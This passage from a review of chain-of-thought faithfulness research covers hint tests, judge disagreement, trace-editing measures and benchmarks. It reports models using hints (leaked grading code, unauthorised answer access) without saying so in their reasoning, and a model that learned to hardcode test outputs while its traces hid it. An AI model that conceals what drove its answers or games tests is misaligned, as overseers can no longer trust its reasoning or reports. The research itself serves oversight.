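If 200 of 1,000 answers move to the hinted option and 50 of their traces mention the hint, the admission rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 traces, even any that mention the hint.

Models often answer differently on a second try, so an answer can also change for reasons other than the hint. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 rerun of the test at Redwood Research, found that when Claude Opus 4.1 was asked again, without a hint, a question it had got wrong, it answered correctly about 31% of the time. When a hint points to the correct answer, a trace can therefore fail the test for omitting a hint that had no effect. Hints that point to a wrong answer largely avoid this problem.

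### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could be swayed by a suggested answer, or by a pattern in the position of correct answers, without mentioning it in their explanations. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included a claim of unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for R1, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study.

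Newer studies often report much higher rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study.

In recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic described the test as unworkable because the models rarely followed the hints any more. Redwood disputes this. In its rerun, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5, still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them fairly often and rarely mentioned them. For many of the newest models, however, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions.

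The rerun also found that all thirty models admitted to wrong hints more often than to correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and fell to 19 after excluding questions the model sometimes got right without a hint. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured with wrong hints may therefore overestimate how often models admit to using helpful ones.

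How often a trace discloses the use of a hint also depends on where the hint appears and what form it takes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The information came either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Every model recorded the decision less often when the information came from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when it read a summary. An AI agent that searches files and inboxes will get much of its information as raw material from tools, which is the form the models disclosed least.

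Gema and colleagues also report a second number, the share of all hinted cases in which the answer follows the hint without an admission:

hidden influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − admission rate).

The admission rate can get worse while the number of hidden influences improves. Suppose that before a change in training, 400 of 1,000 answers follow a hint, and 100 of those traces admit it. Afterwards, only 100 answers follow the hint, and 10 of those traces admit it. The admission rate has fallen from 25% to 10%, but the number of hidden influences has also fallen, from 300 to 90. The 25% and the 10% describe different sets of questions, because the training changed which answers follow the hint. A developer comparing two versions of a model should look at both the admission rate and the number of hidden influences.

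### Three classifiers and one set of traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young asked how much an admission rate depends on who, or what, reads the traces. He took the 10,276 cases from his tests in which an answer had moved to the hint, and classified them in three ways. A search for 38 patterns of words found admissions in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of three language models, which voted on the traces where the search had found nothing, raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone with instructions to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (The 74.4% is uncertain, because Young's separate results for each type of hint imply about 82% for the word search.)

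The disagreements are larger than the overall rates show. The table compares the combined method with Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives kappa, which measures their agreement on individual traces beyond chance.

| Hint | Cases | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The prompt shows an earlier answer as the model's own | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
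| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The prompt includes leaked grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| The prompt offers unauthorised access to the answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For suggested answers, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of traces. Given how often each reported an admission, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the combined method reported an admission and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

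Young attributes the disagreement between the word search and Claude Sonnet 4 to two meanings of "admit". He describes a typical trace in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as an admission because the trace mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. If the goal is to learn what the model relied on, Claude's stricter reading is better here, because the model had given a different answer before it saw the suggestion.

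The admission rate also depends on which text is checked. Using keyword counts, Young found admissions in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that in 55.4% of cases the admission appeared only in the private reasoning.

Differences between judges probably explain part of the rise in DeepSeek-R1's admission rate since 2025. Redwood's rerun, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as its main judge, found a much higher rate than Anthropic had. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces, the rate fell close to Anthropic's. In one trace, R1 argues at length for option C, repeatedly mentions leaked code that favours B, ends its private reasoning with C, and then answers B. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as an admission and Claude 3 Opus did not. The change of judge may not explain the whole rise, because R1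 also followed wrong hints much less often in the rerun than in the original study, and Redwood couldn't explain why.

### Reliable measurement comes before validation

Medicine separates the quality of a measurement from its value as a surrogate. The FDA-NIH glossary defines "analytical validation" as showing that a test's performance, such as its accuracy and precision, is acceptable under a set procedure. Analytical validation doesn't show that the reading is useful, but a cholesterol trial would be hard to interpret if two laboratories got very different readings from the same blood.

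Hint admission doesn't yet meet that standard. By the combined method, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of Young's 12 models, with a rate of 98.9%, and OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth, with 71.9%. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, Qwen ranks seventh, with 68.3%, and OLMo third, with 81.0%. If the intervention were replacing the Qwen model with the OLMo one, admission would fall by 27 points under the first method and rise by 13 under the second. A trial-level analysis starts from each intervention's effect on the surrogate, and here the two methods give effects in opposite directions. Scoring more traces wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is systematic.

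A judge can also report about the right number of admissions while misclassifying individual traces. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 100 traces. Their error rates imply that people found 16 admissions and the judge reported 14, but only 5 traces were on both lists. The judge agreed with people on 80% of traces, less than the 84% it would have reached by never reporting an admission.

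Judges agreed more closely in the study by Gema and colleagues, where two judges from different companies ranked the 15 models similarly (a correlation of 0.85), though one gave a higher admission rate than the other for every model. Developers can reduce the problem by settling on one judge, one set of instructions and one rule for which text the judge reads before comparing versions, and by checking a sample against human labels. Young had no human labels, so his results show that the classifiers disagree but not which one is right.

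### Is an omission unfaithful?

A more basic objection would remain even if the judge were perfectly reliable. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a short narrative. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but what it includes may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and their judge found no admission of using the hint in roughly 80% or more of the cases where the answer changed. They then tested these traces in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of school science questions, it changed in 58 of 95 cases when the hint was a black square marking an option. For Gemma-3-4B on another set, with a professor's suggestion as the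 hint, it changed in none of 83 cases. In a second test, they made the model unlearn individual steps. They found a step that affected the answer in at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that this test could assess.

Defenders of the hint test can accept these results, because a trace can affect the answer and still omit what shaped the trace itself.

Zaman and Srivastava next tested whether models given a larger budget would mention the hints they had left out. In their abstract, they attribute the omissions to "tight token limits", but the experiment gave the models more attempts, not longer traces. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following traces would mention the hint. With the professor's suggestion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With the black squares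 or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, it barely rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that leave out the professor are incomplete, and that the flat results for the other two hints show the measure can distinguish incompleteness from real unfaithfulness.

That conclusion is doubtful, because simple chance would produce much the same pattern. If each trace has an independent probability *q* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention is

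1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

In the original test on the science questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of cases and the metadata in 0.4%. With 16 attempts, the formula gives about a 95% chance of at least one mention for the professor and 7% for the metadata. The professor curve is steep and the metadata curve nearly flat only because their starting rates differ. Someone who reads only one of the 16 traces also won't see an admission in any of the others.

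The best evidence for the objection comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let *p*(question, trace) be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original trace) − *p*(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted trace) − *p*(original question, original trace).

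The "hinted trace" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% with the original question and trace, 35% when the hint is added to the question but the trace stays the same, and 40% when the question stays the same but the hinted trace replaces the original. The direct effect is then 25 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

When the hint was the professor's suggestion, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets, even though the traces never mentioned the hint. In one example, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed. The hint apparently led the model to a strained argument, and such arguments then made the hinted answer more likely. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that these traces are often more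 than after-the-fact excuses, and that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it doesn't help them reach an answer.

So an omission does not prove that the written steps played no part. But the hint mattered, because the answer changed when the researchers added it. A reader who sees only the argument about the path learns one real cause of the answer but cannot tell that a professor's remark prompted it. If a faithful trace has to reflect the information the model relied on as well as its steps, this trace is not faithful, though it may reflect the steps correctly.

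### Hints that need working out

Most hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a model's internal activity before it began writing predicted hint use as well as a monitor that read the whole trace.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) therefore tested hints that take some work to use, such as a sum buried in a software log. METR, which evaluates AI models, paired these hints with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the hint. Among 21,272 traces where the models needed to write to use the hint, researchers found only three that may have neither mentioned it nor shown the steps for working it out. The models were still unreliable by the stricter standard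 of mentioning the hint. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports a similar contrast between simple and complex hints across 11 models.

METR also gave a model the problem, the trace and the answer, and had it guess whether the solver had used a hint. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on the simplest hints, which were often missing from the traces. The test made detection fairly easy, since a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper solution, and METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the hints. Still, a low admission rate doesn't mean a monitor will miss the hint's influence.

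### What an admission rate supports

Young's results would let a developer say that when someone's wrong suggestion changed these models' answers to multiple-choice questions, the traces gave the suggestion as a reason 54% of the time, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Dropping any of those conditions would make the claim unsafe, because the rate changes with the type of hint, its source, whether it is correct, and the judge. The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a stated context of use, and that practice would suit this measure well.

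A low rate of admitting to hints is more informative than a high one. If a model often leaves out hints that changed its answer, we can't assume that its traces list everything important. A high rate shows only that the model discloses that kind of hint, and the rest of the trace could still contain steps the model never used. Zaman and Srivastava warn against rewarding models for mentioning artificial hints, which could teach them to report hints such as a professor's opinion without making them more open about other influences.

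Users also can't rely on the hint test to decide which ordinary traces to trust, because it works only when someone has planted a hint and knows how the model answers without it. But unlike length or a verifier score, the test compares the trace with a known cause of the answer, so researchers also use it to check other measures of faithfulness.

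## Whether editing the trace changes the answer

The hint test depends on a judge's reading of the trace. Researchers can instead edit the trace and check whether the model's answer changes. If the model relied on its written steps, changing them should usually change the answer.

### Four ways to edit a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues used four kinds of edit in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose a model solves the triangle problem by writing, "The third side is 13 cm. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, so the answer is 30 cm."

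Cutting the trace short means stopping it after, say, the first sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 30, it didn't need the rest. It may have settled on the answer early and written the remaining steps to fit it.

The researchers insert a mistake by having another model rewrite one step, so that the third side becomes 16 cm, and then let the original model continue from there. An answer of 33 shows that the model used the step. An answer of 30 is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the step or noticed the error. The edits in *Breaking the Chain* have the same ambiguity.

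Paraphrasing tests whether a model hides useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where no reader would notice it. If so, rewording the trace would destroy that information, and accuracy should fall. The model that reworded the trace never saw the question, which kept it from adding its own solution.

The last kind of edit replaces the trace with a row of dots. If the model does better with the dots than with no trace, it benefits from the extra computation that comes with a longer text, and some of that computation may not be visible in the normal trace.

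Lanham and colleagues tried these edits on a 175-billion-parameter model answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged four sentences. The table covers five of the sets. Its second and third columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
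|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Harder school science | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model could usually give the answer without a trace. More surprisingly, on the logic questions the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can rely heavily on reasoning that barely improves its accuracy. The accuracy gain from a trace would therefore be a poor surrogate for how much the model relies on it.

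Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy about the same, and filler dots never improved it. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for models trained to reason at length. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models used filler for hidden computation.

Reliance on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier.

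Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers, and that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be accurate. The hint tests showed that a trace can also affect the answer while omitting the hint that shaped that answer.

### Confidence instead of answers

A model can give the same answer after an edit and be much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure confidence. Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Let the margin be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest rival. Ye and colleagues divide the margin by a constant *S*, the typical spread of that model's scores, to get the logit difference LD. Their measure, normalised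 logit difference decay, is

NLDD = 100 × (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)) / |LD(clean)|.

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If corrupting it raises the margin from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer.

*S* cancels out of the formula because it is the same for the clean and the corrupted trace. Ye and colleagues introduced it to compare models whose scores run on different scales, but any comparability between models comes from dividing by the clean margin.

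The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They might change "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" in a school mathematics problem, or "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus" in a logic puzzle about invented creatures. They then deleted everything after the changed step.

| Model | NLDD, logic puzzles | NLDD, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
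| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models were 99% or 100% accurate on both tasks, so accuracy does not reveal these differences. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the logic puzzles in advance and that its written steps only interfere.

Ye and colleagues corrupted a step and deleted everything after it, so their score mixes the effect of the error with the effect of the missing text, as they acknowledge. Gemma might be more confident just because the trace is shorter. A useful control would cut the trace at the same place but leave the last remaining step correct. Any difference in score between the two shortened traces would then be due to the error.

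They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage, and place it 70–85% of the way through the trace. They suggest that developers could delete most of the steps after it. But the horizon varies more widely in their results, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, it was the last step, so there were no later steps to delete.

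### The last words of a trace

The final steps of a trace may matter most because they contain the hardest reasoning, or only because they state the answer. Garcia separated these possibilities using worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24."

Garcia gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen model each solution and measured how often it answered correctly. Accuracy was 97% with intact solutions and 21% when the last third was corrupted, while corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy. Most of the effect of corrupting the last third came from the line that stated the answer. When Garcia removed that line and repeated the test, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third reduced it slightly more.

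In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the reasoning made little difference when the answer line was correct. But when the line was wrong, correct reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. A study that corrupted only the reasoning, leaving a correct answer line, would therefore wrongly suggest that the models didn't use the steps.

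The position of the wrong answer also affects the score. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41% when the wrong answer came at the end of the solution and 94% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

These results don't show that models ignore their steps while writing them. Garcia also had the three-billion-parameter model write its own solutions and interrupted it to ask for an answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three, and 56% when allowed to finish, so it evidently needed to write the steps to reach the answer. Giving it a finished trace tests how it reads a solution, and looking at the last line is a sensible way to do that.

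Garcia ran a corruption test modelled on the one by Lanham and colleagues, using traces with and without the line that states the answer. Removing that line changed which steps appeared to matter most. This is a good reason for caution about studies that corrupt finished traces, but it applies less to the test by Lanham and colleagues. When they inserted a mistake, they had the model write everything after it, including the final answer. They also paraphrased only the beginning of each trace, because they had noticed that the last steps almost always state the answer. Their cutting test is more vulnerable to this problem because it compares each shortened trace with a complete one that usually ends in the answer.

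The effect seems to fade in larger models, though not at a predictable size. Given correct reasoning with a wrong last line, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 59% of the time, the 14-billion version 6% and the 32-billion version 1%. But two other models with about 14 billion parameters followed it 30% and 48% of the time. Garcia tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so how often leading models follow the wrong line is unknown.

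Garcia recommends that researchers check how well the model does without any trace, record where the trace states the answer, and corrupt each part of the trace in turn. If traces end in an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the test without that line, though this can go wrong too. When Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, the seven-billion-parameter model put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 problems.

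### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Each of these edits looks for one kind of failure. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from a general principle, which is that anything in the prompt that affects the answer should do so by way of the trace. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer. They require three properties:

- Sufficiency: the trace largely determines the answer, so *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
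- Completeness: for someone who has read the trace, the prompt is no further help in predicting the answer, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace would change the answer.

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain, 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. *I* is the amount by which the prompt reduces the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace:

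*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) = *H*(*A* | *C*) − *H*(*A* | *P*, *C*).

Suppose that, after reading a trace, a reader thinks the model is equally likely to choose either of two options. The prompt contains a professor's remark in favour of one of them, and a reader who also sees the remark can be certain which option the model will choose. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so *I* is 1 bit. The trace is incomplete because it omits something that decided the answer.

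Completeness has the same form as Prentice's fourth condition, as does Wang, Alazali and Zhong's definition of perfect stepwise reasoning. Jia and colleagues don't mention surrogates, so the comparison is an extrapolation, but the two statements match term by term:

*f*(*Y* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*Y* | *S*)

*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) = *p*(*A* | *C*).

The prompt corresponds to the treatment *Z*, the trace to the surrogate *S*, and the answer to the outcome *Y*. The second equation holds exactly when *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is zero. Because the surrogate here is the whole trace, meeting this condition wouldn't validate length or a verifier score as a stand-in for faithfulness.

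Completeness also shares a weakness with Prentice's condition, because both describe associations. If a trace ends with "the answer is 30 cm", anyone can predict the answer from it, whether or not the model used the derivation above that line. The trace is therefore sufficient, and it is also complete because it leaves no uncertainty for the prompt to reduce. Garcia's last-words problem therefore affects both properties too, unless researchers leave the answer line out of *C*. Only necessity requires an experiment, and it is the property that could reveal that the model didn't use the derivation.

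### Checking the measures against hint admission

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, so Jia and colleagues approximate them. To approximate sufficiency, they give a different model the trace without the prompt and calculate the uncertainty in its answer.

They approximate the other properties in two ways. The first is to block the model's access to either the prompt or the trace when it answers, and measure how much its answer probabilities change. A large change when the prompt is blocked is a sign of incompleteness, and a large change when the trace is blocked is meant to be a sign of necessity. The second is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the model's representation of each word, and compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's.

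To check the measures, they compared two models on difficult science questions with hints, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgment rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should score Qwen as more faithful.

The uncertainty measure and both sensitivity measures ranked the two models correctly. The necessity measure based on blocking the trace ranked them the wrong way round, by a statistically significant margin. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased but don't identify the cause. The cause may be that the hint is still in the prompt when the trace is blocked. A model that openly wrote "the professor suggests D, so I'll choose D" could choose D again from the hint alone. Its answer would barely change, and the measure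 would score its honest trace as unnecessary.

In a model that had become nearly certain of its answers after training, the size of the shift caused by blocking the prompt depended heavily on how certain the model was. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the sensitivity measures, which were more stable.

This check is encouraging but very small. Two models give only two data points at trial level, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Statistical significance here means that the researchers had enough traces to tell these two models apart, not that the measure would rank a third correctly. A measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of putting two models in the right order. The check also compares the measure with a hint-admission rate, which can itself change considerably depending on the judge.

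In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also trained a small model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. It learned to write programs that just listed the expected outputs. After ordinary training, its traces almost never revealed this. Three of four modified training methods made the traces reveal it much more often and reduced the prompt's share of the sensitivity, while the fourth did neither.

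A good trial-level surrogate would produce this pattern, and a larger model showed it too. But the researchers designed these methods to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer, which the sensitivity measure tracks. The measure might be less reliable for changes that work in some other way, such as a new prompt or a penalty for long traces.

### Scoring only the questions a model gets right

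Researchers who run edit studies also have to decide which questions to count. Ye and colleagues say they kept only those the model answered correctly, to avoid confusing unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task. But they also report a score for Gemma on a bracket-matching task where its accuracy was 0%, so it is unclear how strictly they applied this rule. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much keeping only correctly answered questions changes the result.

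Their letters have new meanings. *A* is now 1 if the model's answer changes appropriately after an edit and 0 if it doesn't, while *C* is 1 if the model's original answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Using E for an average over all questions, the score for the full set is E[*A*]. The score for correctly answered questions alone is E[*AC*] / E[*C*], because *AC* is 1 only when both things happen. The selection gap is the difference:

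E[*AC*] / E[*C*] − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*] × E[*C*]) / E[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1).

The last step uses the definition of covariance and that the average of *C* is the share of correct answers. The formula needs no assumptions about how the model works. Counting only correct answers inflates the score whenever the model responds better to edits on the questions it gets right. The gap disappears if correctness and the response to edits are uncorrelated, or if the model gets everything right.

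Suppose a model answers 100 questions.

| | Appropriate change | No appropriate change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct original answer | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong original answer | 15 | 25 |

The answer changes appropriately on 60% of all the questions and on 45 of the 60 correct ones, or 75%. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, and dividing it by 0.6, the proportion correct, gives the gap of 15 percentage points between the two rates.

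The gap can make training appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose further training raises the number of correct answers to 90, and 57 of these and 3 of the 10 wrong answers change appropriately. The overall score is still 60%, but the score among correct answers has fallen from 75% to 63%. A developer who looked only at correct answers would think the training had made the model less faithful. A drug trial that compared quality of life only among survivors would have a similar problem, because the drug can affect who survives. CAST also selected its patients, by how well they responded to the drugs, but it did so before randomising them, so the two groups remained comparable.

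Pan and Pan measured the gap on artificial arithmetic problems in which each step uses earlier results. They asked each problem once unchanged and once with an intermediate value replaced, and a program calculated the right answer to both. For ZhipuAI's model GLM-5.3, the 1,000 problems divided as follows.

| | Appropriate change | No appropriate change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct original answer | 299 | 216 |
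| Wrong original answer | 208 | 277 |

GLM-5.3 scored 507 out of 1,000 (50.7%) over all the problems and 299 out of 515 (58.1%) over those it got right, so scoring only correct answers raised the result by 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. Of these three, only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant by itself. Problems with fewer steps were easier to answer, both originally and after the edit. Differences in the number of steps account for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

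These numbers illustrate the formula well, but they are weak evidence about faithfulness. Pan and Pan edited the problem, not the model's trace, so an "appropriate change" means the model correctly solved a slightly different problem. A model that is good at one version will tend to be good at the other, whether or not its answers depend on its trace. The gap could be larger or smaller in a test that edits the trace.

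Restricting the analysis to correct answers is sometimes reasonable. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found this restriction in the study of Putnam problems by Arcuschin and colleagues, who wanted to know how often a right answer rests on a bad argument. For a general measure of faithfulness, Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace whenever researchers can work out what the edited answer should be. Researchers can't do this for most questions in ordinary language. Even in arithmetic, it is hard to interpret cases where a model gets the original problem wrong and the edited one right, as GLM-5.3 did 208 times.

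## Faithfulness measures tested against known computation

To find out whether a faithfulness measure works, researchers have to test it on traces whose faithfulness they already know. The faithfulness of ordinary traces isn't known, so researchers either construct special cases or ask people to label what models write.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Doctors judge a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, the best available way to tell who has the disease. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that these studies assume the standard is always right, so every disagreement counts against the new test. They cite an early COVID-19 study that compared chest scans with a single PCR test. Only 25% of people with a negative PCR result had a clear scan, so the scans seemed very prone to false alarms. But PCR can miss early infections,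 so some of those alarms may have been correct.

Suppose people label traces as faithful or unfaithful and get 20% of them wrong. A perfect measure of faithfulness would agree with the labels only 80% of the time, while a measure that made exactly the same mistakes as the people would always agree with them and so appear better.

### Answers that reveal the computation

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built BonaFide, a 2026 benchmark for faithfulness measures, from tasks whose output shows which intermediate computation took place. This avoids relying on anyone's interpretation.

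For example, a prompt might contain last year's price list and this year's, and ask for the current cost of two apples and a pear. Last year an apple cost 3 and a pear 5, which gives 11. This year they cost 4 and 7, which gives 15. A model that answers 11 has almost certainly used last year's prices. Its trace is unfaithful if it describes using this year's prices. A statement in the trace that the model used last year's would be faithful, even though the answer is wrong.

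Such a label covers only what can be inferred from the answer. Here it shows which list the model used, but not why it used the wrong one. The method also needs tasks where different computations produce different answers. It wouldn't work for the triangle problem, because a model would answer 30 cm whether it remembered the answer or worked it out.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found AUCs below 0.5 for measures that edit the trace or the prompt. This means the measures tended to rate unfaithful traces above faithful ones.

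### Two models with different reasons for one answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the known computation by altering a model. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions, one given the false fact that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

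A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The table shows how often five measures did so, for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. Guessing would give 50%. The first four measures use the edits Lanham and colleagues introduced. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the question that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
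|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the explanation short | 75%, 42% | 50%, 30% | 47%, 29% | 49%, 47% |
| Replacing it with filler | 82%, 28% | 55%, 55% | 43%, 27% | 52%, 47% |
| Inserting a mistake | 49%, 41% | 58%, 60% | 58%, 42% | 44%, 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 56%, 56% | 56%, 51% | 61%, 58% | 51%, 54% |
| CC-SHAP | 56%, 60% | 32%, 94% | 54%, 51% | 49%, 54% |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure, beating guessing by a small but statistically significant margin in five of its eight tests. No measure was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions.

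The labels are more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other model's, as it should if the alteration had worked. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time on the analogies, which required the model to accept false capital cities, so the 94% and the 32% may mean very little. Fact-checking is the fairest test, and there the filler measure was right 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, so a developer who had validated it on Qwen would have been badly misled about Gemma.

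Two design features probably make the measures look worse than they are. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the models by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. A model that has just read that Rihanna is a researcher can answer "no" without any explanation, so a measure that tests whether the answer depends on the explanation can show little effect. The scoring also counts ties as failures. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer flipped, the measure that cuts the explanation short rated the faithful explanation higher in just 3% of fact-checking pairs. Presumably the answer usually stayed the same for both explanations, which would make the measure insensitive rather than biased towards unfaithful explanations.

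The researchers also tried changing the models' weights instead of the prompt, and having a model write its own explanations. The measures generally did worse in both cases, so the shortcuts in the main experiments don't explain all of the poor results.

### Preferences that the experimenters chose

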